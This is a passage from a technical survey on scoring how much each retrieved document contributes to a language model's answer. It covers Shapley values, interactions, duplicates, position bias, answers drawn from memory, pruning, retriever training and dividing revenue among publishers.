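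A developer who has measured all 1,024 subsets of ten documents can compute the interaction index for all 45 pairs without another model call. But the index can understate redundancy when there are many copies of a document. Suppose there are three interchangeable copies, and including one adds 39 to the utility, the same as including all three. Two of them have an interaction of −39 when the third is absent and 0 when it is present, which the index averages to −19.5. With ten copies, the index for each pair is −4.3.

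Measuring each pair only in the full prompt reduces the work to 56 evaluations: the full set, the ten single removals and the 45 double removals. This fails to detect the overlap among the three copies, because removing any two leaves a third that still supplies the answer. Another 56 evaluations, of the empty set, each document alone and each pair alone, would show the interaction of −39 and bring the total to 112.

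A negative interaction can mean that documents conflict, as well as that they repeat each other. Suppose the target answer is "sunny" and document 3 reports clouds. The answer's log-probability might be −40 with neither document, −2 with document 1, −45 with document 3 and −20 with both, giving an interaction of −13. The conflict is visible in the individual scores, because document 3's Shapley value is negative (−11.5).

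Interactions also depend on the scale of the utility. The complementary pair in the Suvsambil table has no interaction in log-probability but looks strongly synergistic in plain probability, where the whole answer has a probability near zero with either document alone and 0.37 with both. Interaction scores are comparable only when the utility is the same.

### Finding interactions in long prompts

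A prompt with 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few combinations matter and search for those. They write the utility as a sum of terms, one for each group $T$ of sources,

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T).$$

Each term is plus or minus depending on whether $S$ contains an even or odd number of the sources in $T$. The coefficient $F(T)$ is large if the group $T$ matters. SPEX chooses which sources to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy channel. It then uses the changes in the model's output to identify the groups with large coefficients.

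Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B on HotpotQA, treating each sentence as a source. They measured how well each method predicted the utility of 10,000 random ablations per question. On long inputs from HotpotQA and two other datasets, SPEX predicted up to 20% better than methods that give each source a single score. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

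The method takes about 20,000 model calls for 100 sources, or nearly three hours at half a second each. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this about tenfold. Their method works as follows:

1. Remove random groups of sources and measure the utility each time.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a standard prediction method that adds up many small decision trees, to the results.
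3. Extract the coefficients $F(T)$ from the trees and keep the largest.
4. Re-estimate those coefficients from the measurements if this improves predictions on held-out data.

Trees suit the task because an interaction among several sources usually comes with interactions among smaller groups of those sources. Butler and colleagues found that, for the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one source were also among the strongest. They measured this on film reviews and image captions, not on retrieved documents.

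With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, ProxySPEX predicted the effects of ablations better than LASSO, the regression that ContextCite uses. It kept improving with more ablations, while LASSO levelled off. Removing the sentences ProxySPEX selected also changed the output more. However, these tests used at least about 1,300 ablations for 100 sentences, while ContextCite often needs 32 to find the main sources. For ten documents, neither method is necessary, because evaluating all 1,024 subsets gives every interaction exactly.

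Both teams warn that interactions are harder to interpret than single-document scores. A practical compromise is to compute the single-document scores first, then test interactions only among the top few documents. Testing four documents this way takes at most 16 evaluations, with the other documents left in the prompt.

### Removing, replacing and duplicating a passage

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tests three changes to one retrieved passage: removing it, replacing it with a passage that does not support the answer, and adding a second copy. The model saw five passages and had to answer from those alone. Where possible, Jain and Vedam changed a passage that the model reported using and that was marked in the dataset as supporting the answer, so the effects are larger than for a typical passage. The table gives the share of correct answers.

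| Test | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B, 200 questions | 0.585 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.585 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B, 100 questions | 0.540 | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.510 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2, 100 questions | 0.690 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.670 |

Removal and replacement had nearly the same effect, which is reassuring for methods based on deletion. Replacement keeps the number of passages constant, so it should have been much less harmful if the damage came mainly from having fewer passages. Whether the replacement was random, similar to the question or similar to the original passage made no difference to accuracy.

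Duplication barely affected the answers, even though an exact copy would sharply lower a passage's leave-one-out score and Shapley value. A low score may therefore reflect the other retrieved passages more than the passage itself.

Jain and Vedam argue that duplication still changes the model's behaviour. They combine changes in the passages the model reports using, in its answer and in its stated confidence into one measure, which rose from 0 to 0.074. The evidence for a meaningful change is weak. The measure can't be negative, so any change raises its average above zero. If the copy has its own label, listing that label also raises the measure. A small change in how often the model cited HotpotQA's labelled supporting passages did not recur with GPT-5.2.

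CUE-R calls a passage redundant if changing it affects neither the answer nor the model's reported behaviour. When the change is removal, both irrelevant and duplicated passages can fit this definition. Only removing passages together can distinguish the two, and Jain and Vedam did this for 51 HotpotQA questions with at least two supporting passages in the prompt. F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference, dropped by 0.205 without the first passage, by 0.186 without the second, and by 0.493 without both.

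They describe the large joint drop as synergy, but the interaction as defined here is negative (0.205 + 0.186 − 0.493 = −0.102). If the passages had been useful only together, removing either one would have caused the full drop. In one of their examples, the model could identify a book series from either of two articles and failed only when both were missing, which is redundancy. This pattern appeared in seven of the 51 questions (13.7%).

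The two passages were also very unequal, which the averages don't show. Jain and Vedam report that the joint drop exceeded the larger of the two single drops by only 0.046 on average. Removing the more important passage must therefore have caused an average drop of about 0.45, and removing the other a drop slightly below zero. In most of these two-step questions, one passage was decisive and the other hardly affected the answer, much as in the experiment with invented facts. Removing the less important passage sometimes improved the answer, which explains about half of the negative interaction, and the rest reflects passages that could substitute for each other.

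### Position bias and averaging over orders

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) defines position bias as a significant change in a model's performance depending on where the passage with the answer appears in the prompt. Attribution scores can reflect this bias, which is hard to spot because retrievers usually put the most relevant documents first, as in Randl and colleagues' setup, so a high score for the first document may come from its content or its position.

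Patel and colleagues measured the effect of source order on MaxShapley with 30 MuSiQUE questions that each had exactly two relevant sources. With Claude Haiku 3.5, agreement with the human labels was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when all the sources were in random order. Correctly identifying both relevant sources instead of one on five or six of the 30 questions would produce the same increase. A test that always puts the relevant documents first, as the experiment with invented facts did, may therefore make a method look better than it is.

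Shuffling the documents once changes which one benefits from being first but does not remove the bias. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports Shapley-based shares for up to six pieces of evidence on questions where the evidence conflicts. After shuffling, the first piece still received the largest share, from 27% to 59% depending on the model and the type of conflict.

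Averaging over several orders works better. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of audio models, describes how researchers reduce position bias in multiple-choice tests by averaging a model's predictions over all orders of the options or over rotations. Ten documents have far too many orders to try, but only ten rotations, which together put each document in each position once. At 64 evaluations per rotation, scoring all ten takes 640 evaluations.

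Rotations leave one imbalance, because a document that comes directly before another in the original order still does so in nine of the ten rotations. Adding the reverse of every order fixes this but doubles the computation. A developer with less computing power can use just the original order and its reverse, which puts each document before every other document once, although the documents in the middle stay near the middle.

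It is best to compute a complete set of scores for each of several document orders, then average the sets. If the order changes between two evaluations within a set, the difference in their results reflects both the document's effect and the effect of reordering. A document's score that varies widely between sets depends heavily on the document's position. *OrdShap* (2025) formalises this for models that take sequences as input by giving each feature one score for its value and another for its position.

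Like shuffling, averaging is better suited to paying publishers than to explaining a single answer. It also doesn't remove the advantage of a duplicate whose wording the model copied, because the target answer keeps that wording whatever order the documents are in.

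## When the model already knew the answer

A document that states the answer can score close to zero even when no other document repeats it, because the model may have learned the fact in training. An irrelevant document also scores close to zero. Suppose that a developer asks one model for the capital of Germany and for the capital of the invented country Suvsambil. For each question, document A states the answer and document B describes the landscape. The log-probabilities are made up:

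| Documents in the prompt | v, "Berlin" | v, "Savrak" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | −12.00 |
| B only | −0.06 | −12.00 |
| A only | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| A and B | −0.02 | −0.02 |

For "Savrak", document A has a Shapley value of 11.98 and document B has 0. For "Berlin", the values are 0.035 and −0.005, and you can't tell from them that A answers the question and B doesn't. As the first row of the table shows, the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 95% without any documents, so A can add almost nothing. Rescaling the scores to add up to 100% would hide how little A added, because A would then get 117% for "Berlin" and 100% for "Savrak".

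Parametric knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training, acts like another copy of document A that no ablation can remove. If we could remove it, the two copies would split the credit about equally. Because it is always present, it in effect comes first in every order of arrival, and document A gets credit only for what it adds to that knowledge.

Questions of this kind are common in standard test sets. In *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, Barak Or (2026) gave four models questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA without any passages. For 52% to 62% of the questions, the correct answer had a typical probability per token above 5%. This threshold is low, but a model that hadn't learned the answer would rarely exceed it.

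The paper also proposes a score for how much the passages helped, relative to how much they could have helped:

$$\mathrm{NCU} = \max\left[0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{S_{\text{prior}} - S_{\text{post}}}{S_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon}\right)\right].$$

$S_{\text{prior}}$ is the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer without passages, $S_{\text{post}}$ is the same with them, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If each capital is one token, the score is 0.998 for "Savrak" and 0.6 for "Berlin". The score for "Berlin" is high given that the documents made that answer only 3% more likely. The ratio becomes unstable when the model is nearly certain beforehand. GPT-4o-mini's average was 0.777 with the limits at 0 and 1, but about −7,779 without them. The plain difference $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$ is safer for interpreting attribution scores.

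### Teaching a model the facts and scoring again

It is usually hard to know what a model learned in training. Trinh and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models on cybersecurity texts, and they compared attribution scores before and after. When the models answered multiple-choice questions without any context, fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

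Each of the 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. GPT-4o joined them into one document while keeping track of where each part came from. The experiment covered four methods:

- ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random ablations.
- AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out.
- TracLLM, which repeatedly halves the context and keeps the highest-scoring parts. It scores a part both by removing it and by showing it alone.
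- TokenShapley, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, designed for tracing keywords such as numbers, years and names. It combines Shapley values with a nearest-neighbour search over the model's internal states.

Two of the metrics are the accuracy ratios described earlier. The share recovered tests whether the top passages are sufficient, and the share lost tests whether they are necessary. Trinh and colleagues combine them by taking the square root of their product.

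Ranking consistency compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap,

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d},$$

where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ passages in the two rankings. With $p = 0.5$, as in the main results, half of the weight falls on whether the top passage is the same and a quarter on the overlap between the top two. An overall score, the harmonic mean of consistency and the combined ratio, is high only if both are high. These are the results for Qwen3-8B when only the top passage counts:

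| Method | Share recovered | Share lost | Combined | Ranking consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| TokenShapley | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| AttriBoT | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

TracLLM was best at finding sufficient and necessary passages, but these ratios were measured before fine-tuning, so they don't show how well a method works when the model already has the knowledge in its weights. Ranking consistency is more relevant here because it compares a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across all models and methods, which is worse than it looks, because two unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.33. For AttriBoT and TracLLM on the two smaller models, the ranking after fine-tuning was almost unrelated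 to the ranking before it.

Some of this reshuffling may be noise. When the model already knows the answer, all six scores are small, so accidental differences decide their order. Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to prompts in general. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated texts would show how much of the change comes from learning the facts.

As expected, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all use the answer's log-probability, also shifted towards lower values after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores, which come from internal states, changed only slightly.

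#### Separating documents from memory

The last test measured how well a method's scores separate the two kinds of passage. The methods don't label passages, so Trinh and colleagues added rules that turn scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage is labeled "document" if it has at least an equal share of the positive scores, here one sixth, and "memory" otherwise. The rule for ContextCite and TracLLM also depends on how well the model can produce the answer without context. Source separation precision is the share of passages that get the correct label.

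The best result was 0.52, and guessing would give 0.5. The area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was also about 0.5 for every method.

This shows that nobody should use the scores to identify which passages were in the fine-tuning texts, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are wrong. The test uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any context. Removing a passage should therefore have little effect on the answer, whether or not the passage was in the fine-tuning texts, so even a perfect measure of influence could score near chance. A model can also still use a passage in its context after being trained on it, so the labels don't record which passages influenced the answer.

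Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning is only a stand-in for ordinary training. They also point out that the usual tests can't detect the problem, since these rely on removal too. For example, ContextCite had a linear datamodeling score of 0.97 on TyDi QA with Llama-3-8B, but we can't tell from that result whether a document scored low because it was irrelevant or because the model already knew the answer.

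### Replacing a fact and asking again

Another way to separate documents from memory is to make them disagree. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with a different name and asked the question again. In one example, the edited passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". They measured how often this happened with the memorization ratio,

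$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers that keep the original name and $p_s$ the share that adopt the substitute. Other answers don't count. The ratio rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied the idea to RAG answers with citations:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
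2. Replace it with a false value throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false value, label the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, label it as coming from memory.

A case is discarded if the value also appears in the question or if the new answer leaves the source unclear. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated that date, so its answer was false but came from the passages. When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still wrote 1037 and cited two of them.

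On ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with long answers, the share of claims that came from the model's memory was lowest, at 1.2%, for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters). It was 8.2% for the 7B model and 13.3% for the 14B model. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, 15.7%, so size isn't the only factor. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

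The rates depend heavily on how far the false value is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the year moved by two to five years, 8.2% at the default of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smallest change gives the fairest estimate. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the false value but also stated the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong. These answers count as coming from the passages because they assert the false value. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

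#### The title artefact

An earlier version of the experiment gave higher rates because it edited the text of the passages but not their titles. If the year in a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" was changed to 2029, a model could still read the correct year in the title, and the procedure would wrongly attribute the answer to the model's memory. The mistake was found when people labelled a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their labels differed from the automatic ones in 18 of 97 cases, and this mistake caused 15 of those differences. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

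This is one reason to be careful when comparing rates between studies. Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they tested this by planting text in unrelated passages and checking whether the citation moved. Abbas and colleagues note that the highest figure comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour. In his substitution test, Barak Or found that models fell back on memory in 33% to 47% of conflicts. He again set the threshold for success at a probability of 5% per token, which the original answer can reach even when the model would write the false one.

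### How well scores detect answers from memory

With these labels, Abbas and colleagues could check whether attribution scores identify the claims that came from memory. A claim from memory should lose little probability when passages are removed. They measured how well the scores identified these claims using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC above. Here it is the probability that a random claim from memory gets a higher suspicion score than a random claim from the passages. If two memory claims score 0.9 and 0.4 and three passage claims score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the memory claim scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

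| What the method measures | Mean AUROC, six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Change in predictions at the disputed value, with and without all passages | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Change in the likelihood of the sentence, with and without all passages | 0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Largest drop when one passage is removed (leave-one-out) | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Whether any passage supports the claim | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |

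ContextCite was run only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it had an AUROC of 0.507 with 64 ablations per claim. Leave-one-out had an AUROC of 0.541 on the same claims. Only 35 of those claims came from memory, and the 95% interval for ContextCite runs from 0.413 to 0.605, so the result doesn't show that either method is better.

The table suggests two reasons for the weak results. First, removing one passage leaves any others that state the same fact, so a claim from the passages can look like one from memory. Removing all of them solves this and raises the mean from 0.61 to 0.67. Second, a sentence contains about a dozen tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the disputed value. Looking only at that value raises the mean to 0.79. The smallest model had only six claims from memory, and the mean would be 0.77 without that model.

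The best signal uses entropy, $-\sum_w p(w) \ln p(w)$, which is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens share it. Suppose that without passages a model gives one year 90% and two others 5% each, for an entropy of 0.39. For a year it doesn't know, it might give ten years 10% each, for an entropy of 2.30. Passages that state the year could lower both entropies to 0.11, a drop of 0.28 for the known year and 2.19 for the unknown one. The two cases then have the same entropy when the passages are in the prompt, and measurements taken only in that condition were no better than chance on five of the six models.

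However, this contrast detects whether the model could answer without the passages, which is only a clue to whether its answer came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without passages for 220 claims, and 29 of these (13.2%) came from memory. Of the other 205 claims, six (2.9%) came from memory. AUROC was only 0.651 among the 220 claims, where the distinction matters most.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't accurate enough to act on. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, acting on the flags is justified only when more than half of the flagged claims come from memory, and the best model reached 45%. Their method also covers only claims with a number in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers contain such claims, compared with 17% to 22% of those in two other datasets. Between 19% and 24% of the records had no clear outcome. The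 largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models are likely to have.

### Needed and used

Cohen-Wang and colleagues write in the introduction to their ContextCite paper that when a model takes a statement from its training, context attribution should indicate this by attributing the statement to no part of the context. By that standard, document A's near-zero score for "Berlin" is correct.

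Trinh and colleagues instead think a passage that supports the correct answer should score highly whether or not the model already knows the fact. Their example is software documentation stating that a certain command works in an older version of the pandas library. If the model already knows this, the passage gets a low score, and a system that discards low-scoring passages throws away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer. This is a real risk, but the system should address it by checking whether a passage supports the answer before discarding it. A removal score that ignored the model's knowledge would no longer measure the passage's influence on the answer.

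The defence of removal scores is incomplete, though, because a model can know a fact and still read it from the passage. Of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have produced alone, 191 (87%) followed the edited passages. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) reports a similar figure without creating a conflict between the context and the model's memory. Brink, Boer and Ulmer trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on cases where only the context or only memory could supply a name. The probe separated the two with an F1 score of up to 0.96. When both sources could supply the answer, it attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context.

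The probe may partly react to the answer's presence in the prompt. When Brink and colleagues placed the correct answer in an unrelated paragraph, the probe's score fell to 0.724. Each model also needs its own probe. Still, both experiments suggest that models usually answer from the passage even when they could recall the fact without it. A document's near-zero attribution score is therefore evidence that the answer would have been the same without the document, but the model may still have used it.

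Value substitution also can't show whether a model used a passage that agrees with what it learned in training. It shows whether the answer follows the passage or the model's prior knowledge when the two disagree, but a model that doesn't repeat a false date might still have used the passage when the date was right. Abbas and colleagues note that in ordinary retrieval the context rarely contradicts the model's prior knowledge.

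### Checks to run

**The no-document baseline.** The developer should report $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$ next to the document scores, and should not rely on the ranking if the difference is below 0.69 (a factor of two). The developer should also have the model answer without documents, which works even if the service returns only text. One prompt may fail to bring out what a model knows, so Brink and colleagues tried three and counted a fact as known if any of them produced it.

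**Value substitution** means changing a number or name to another plausible value in every document, title and caption, then asking the question again. The tester separately records answers that object to the source and runs the unedited prompt for comparison, as with planted facts. Khan and Bhuyan planted text in passages that an answer already cited for another sentence. The passage was cited in 79% to 90% of the new answers, compared with all of the answers without the planted text.

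In **token-level scoring**, the developer scores only the tokens that carry the fact, first with and without all the documents and then with single documents removed. The comparison with and without all documents takes two passes through the model. It works best when the developer knows which value is in doubt. AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668 when Abbas and colleagues instead scanned every number in the answer and took the most suspicious one.

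The first two checks together narrow down what a low document score means:

| Can the model answer without documents? | Answer after the substitution | Likely meaning of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| No | New value | Other documents state the same fact, or this one is irrelevant |
| Yes | New value | The answer didn't need the document, but the model may well have read it |
| Yes | Original value | The model relies on its memory for this fact, at least when the sources disagree |
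| No | Original value | The original value is still somewhere in the prompt, or the baseline missed something the model knows |

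## Using the scores: verification, pruning, retriever training and payment

Take the earlier example in which documents A and B are duplicates, including either one or both raises the utility by 30, and document C adds another 10. Suppose also that one sentence of the answer came entirely from C. Four common uses of attribution need different things from these documents:

| Use | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
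| Checking the sentence that came from C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cutting the prompt to two documents | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| Training a retriever | Good find | Good find | Good find |
| Dividing a payment of 40 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The scores needed depend on how they will be used. Verification needs scores for individual sentences of the answer. In pruning, a document's value depends on which other documents stay in the prompt. If documents A and B contain the same information, A is worth keeping only if B is removed. In retriever training, both should count as good results, because retrieving either one is enough. Payments must add up to the amount available.

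### Checking statements

A reader can check a sentence by looking at the passages that influenced it and seeing whether they support it. In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested an automated version with Llama-3-8B:

1. The model answers a question, and ContextCite scores every sentence of the context, using 256 model calls.
2. The model merges the question and its answer into one statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
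3. The model sees only the highest-scoring sentences and says whether the statement follows from them.
4. The probability of "yes" becomes the verification score.

On both HotpotQA and Natural Questions, tested with 1,000 questions each, the verification score separated correct answers from incorrect ones substantially better than when the model checked the statement against the whole context.

Some of the gain may come from giving the model less text. A comparison with sentences chosen for their similarity to the statement would show how much the influence scores add. In the HotpotQA check, the model received the top-scoring sentences along with the full text of every document that contained one.

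The procedure tests whether the documents support a statement, so a statement the model took from a false document will usually get a "yes". If the model answered from memory, the top-scoring sentences may have nothing to do with the statement, and a true statement can get a "no". A "no" is useful to someone who wants every statement backed by a document, but it doesn't show that the statement is false.

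The most influential passages can also reveal planted text, although it is easier to miss when it changes only a detail of the answer.

### Pruning the prompt

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B answer the same kinds of questions again using only the top-scoring sentences. They kept 2 to 16 sentences on HotpotQA, where the context averaged 42, and 8 to 128 on Natural Questions, where it averaged 103. The average F1 score improved on both datasets.

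Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that pruning the context to the sentences behind a wrong answer can help correct it if the model found the right sentences but misread them because other text distracted it. If the model relied on the wrong sentences, pruning keeps them and the mistake remains. This kind of pruning takes far more computation than it saves, since the model has to answer twice and run the ablations in between.

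Which documents to keep depends on how useful they are together. In the example with A, B and C, choosing the two documents with the highest Shapley values would keep both duplicates, A and B, which are worth 30 together, although A and C are worth 40. Leave-one-out scores don't distinguish the duplicates from irrelevant documents. A developer can avoid both problems by removing the document whose removal lowers the utility least, then measuring again before removing another. Once A is gone, removing B would lower the utility by 30, so B stays. Going from ten documents to three this way takes 49 evaluations, while trying every set of three takes 120 and is certain to find the best one.

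#### A learned utility

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, prune sentences before the model writes an answer. They replace the measured utility with a neural network of about three million parameters that maps embeddings of the question and a set of sentences to a number. They train it so that the sentences people labelled as supporting have higher Shapley values than the rest. These Shapley values therefore predict relevance and don't measure influence on an answer.

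Their network makes it easy to compare Shapley values with leave-one-out on the same utility. The two methods ranked sentences almost equally well. On HotpotQA, the AUC against human labels was 0.784 for Shapley and 0.779 for leave-one-out, and on MS MARCO it was 0.773 for both. Leave-one-out took about half the time. In a test with five facts hidden in a long text, the Shapley estimates needed about 500 random orders to match leave-one-out's recall.

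Duplicates can change this result, as Chen and colleagues illustrate with a constructed example. The question asks for the current standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Ten sentences include these five (in paraphrase):

| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| An update changed the dose to 8 mg | 0 | 0.7 |
| The 8 mg dose now applies | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gu Ning issued the update | 0 | 0.5 |
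| Gu Ning issued the 8 mg adjustment | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| The old 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Four irrelevant sentences, about topics such as hallway lighting, score 0 or −0.1 under both methods, so leave-one-out can't distinguish most of the evidence from noise. With room for five sentences, pruning by Shapley value keeps exactly the five in the table. With room for only three, it keeps the cancelled rule and both dose sentences, and the prompt no longer includes who issued the dose. Using Shapley values makes pruning less likely to delete every copy of a fact, but it also wastes space on copies.

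Chen and colleagues then removed about half of the text and had GPT-5.4 answer questions from the rest. The table gives F1 scores for this method and two other pruning methods. Provence is a larger model trained to prune text.

| Dataset | Full context | Shapley Context Pruning | Provence | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.845 | 0.830 | 0.813 | 0.791 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.801 | 0.791 |
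| MuSiQue | 0.662 | 0.585 | 0.590 | 0.482 |

The MuSiQue result comes from a network trained on MS MARCO. Networks trained on MuSiQue did worse, with F1 scores of at most 0.565, although they reached an AUC of about 0.95 against the dataset's labels. Chen and colleagues blame the labels, which mark whole paragraphs as supporting even when only one or two sentences matter.

Pruning lowered F1 on all three datasets, whereas it had helped Llama-3-8B in 2024. This may be because irrelevant text distracts stronger models less, although the pruning methods also differ. In a separate HotpotQA test graded by a model, however, pruning raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.589 with the full context to 0.861. Keeping random sentences also raised the score, to 0.734, which makes the full-context grade hard to trust. With a strong model, it is safer to prune to save tokens than to improve answers.

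### Training a retriever

Retrievers usually look for text that resembles the question, which can miss a passage needed for a later step of reasoning. Xu and colleagues use attribution scores to teach a retriever which passages help the model answer. Their method, SCARLet, works as follows:

1. Collect ten related Wikipedia passages.
2. Have GPT-4o write questions and other tasks from these same passages, along with the correct answers.
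3. For each task, use random removals to score how much each passage helps the model give the correct answer.
4. Sort the scores into high, middle and low groups and discard the middle one.
5. Train the retriever to rank the high group above the low group.

Using the same passages for every task matters because otherwise the retriever could learn which topics go with which task instead of what makes a passage useful.

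They tested the retriever on ten datasets, with 1,000 examples each and three retrieved passages per example. Starting from a standard retriever called BGE, training improved results on eight datasets with Llama-3-8B as the answering model and on seven with Qwen2.5-3B. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Llama-3-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-3B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
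| HotpotQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 39.6 | 41.1 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 44.9 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 83.5 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 74.3 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 83.3 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 62.3 |

The largest of these gains was on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. One question asked who wrote the 1996 historical drama in which William Preston appeared. The passage about the drama looks unlike the question, and BGE ranked it eighth. After training, BGE ranked it third, just high enough for the answering model to receive it. Retrieval of computer code got worse, probably in part because the training data came from Wikipedia.

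The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the attribution scores. Xu and colleagues compared how well attribution methods ranked passages, but didn't train a retriever on another method's scores. Some of the gain may come from the new training questions.

Duplicates and the model's prior knowledge lower the scores of good passages, so the training labels may put some of these passages in the low group and teach the retriever to avoid them. A developer can reduce these problems by merging duplicates first and skipping questions for which $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$ is small.

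### Comparing the retriever with the model

Attribution can also show whether the model relies on the documents the retriever ranks highest. Randl and colleagues combined two retrievers with three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) and gave the models ten documents in the retriever's order. For each document, they estimated a Shapley value for every token of the answer and added up these values.

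They counted two kinds of mismatch. In "wasted retrieval", the retriever's top document is not among the three that most influenced the answer. This happened for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions, depending on the dataset and the pair of systems. In "noise distraction", the most influential document is not among the retriever's top three. This happened for 15.0% to 83.0% of questions.

If the two rankings were unrelated, each figure would be 70%. The figures were lowest on QAMPARI (questions with many answers), where the rankings therefore agreed considerably. On PopQA (questions about facts from Wikidata), the figures for Llama and Qwen were 70% or higher on both measures. Those models may have ignored good documents, but prior knowledge or repeated passages could also have made the scores small and their order partly random.

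Randl and colleagues also propose a single measure of agreement, WARG. It counts a document as used if its share of the positive influence is more than 1.5 times an equal share. The measure is

$$\mathrm{WARG} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{used}} - \bar r_{\text{unused}}}{\text{largest difference possible with as many used documents}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average retriever score. Suppose that five documents have retriever scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the model uses those with scores of 5 and 3. The averages are 4 and 2.33, a difference of 1.67. Using the top two would have given 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so WARG is 0.67.

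Among answers that contained a correct label, high WARG scores were more than twice as common as low ones on PopQA and more than four times as common on QAMPARI. An easy question can lead both systems to the same document, so this doesn't mean that better agreement causes better answers. A high score also doesn't show that an answer is correct, because both systems can favour the same false document.

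### Paying publishers

Search engines that answer questions directly give people less reason to visit the original pages. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate by the marketing firm Seer Interactive that, as of September 2025, click-through rates for ordinary search results were 62% lower when Google showed an AI Overview. Some companies have begun to share revenue with publishers, and they need a rule for dividing it.

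Such a rule should be budget balanced, meaning that it pays out exactly the amount available. Shapley values meet this condition, but leave-one-out scores don't. Rescaling leave-one-out scores to the right total doesn't make them fair. In the example at the start of this section, it would give all the money to the publisher of document C.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, turn the values into payments. If a query earns $r_q$ and the company shares a fraction $\beta$ of it, document $i$ gets

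$$\beta\, r_q\, \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j \phi_j}.$$

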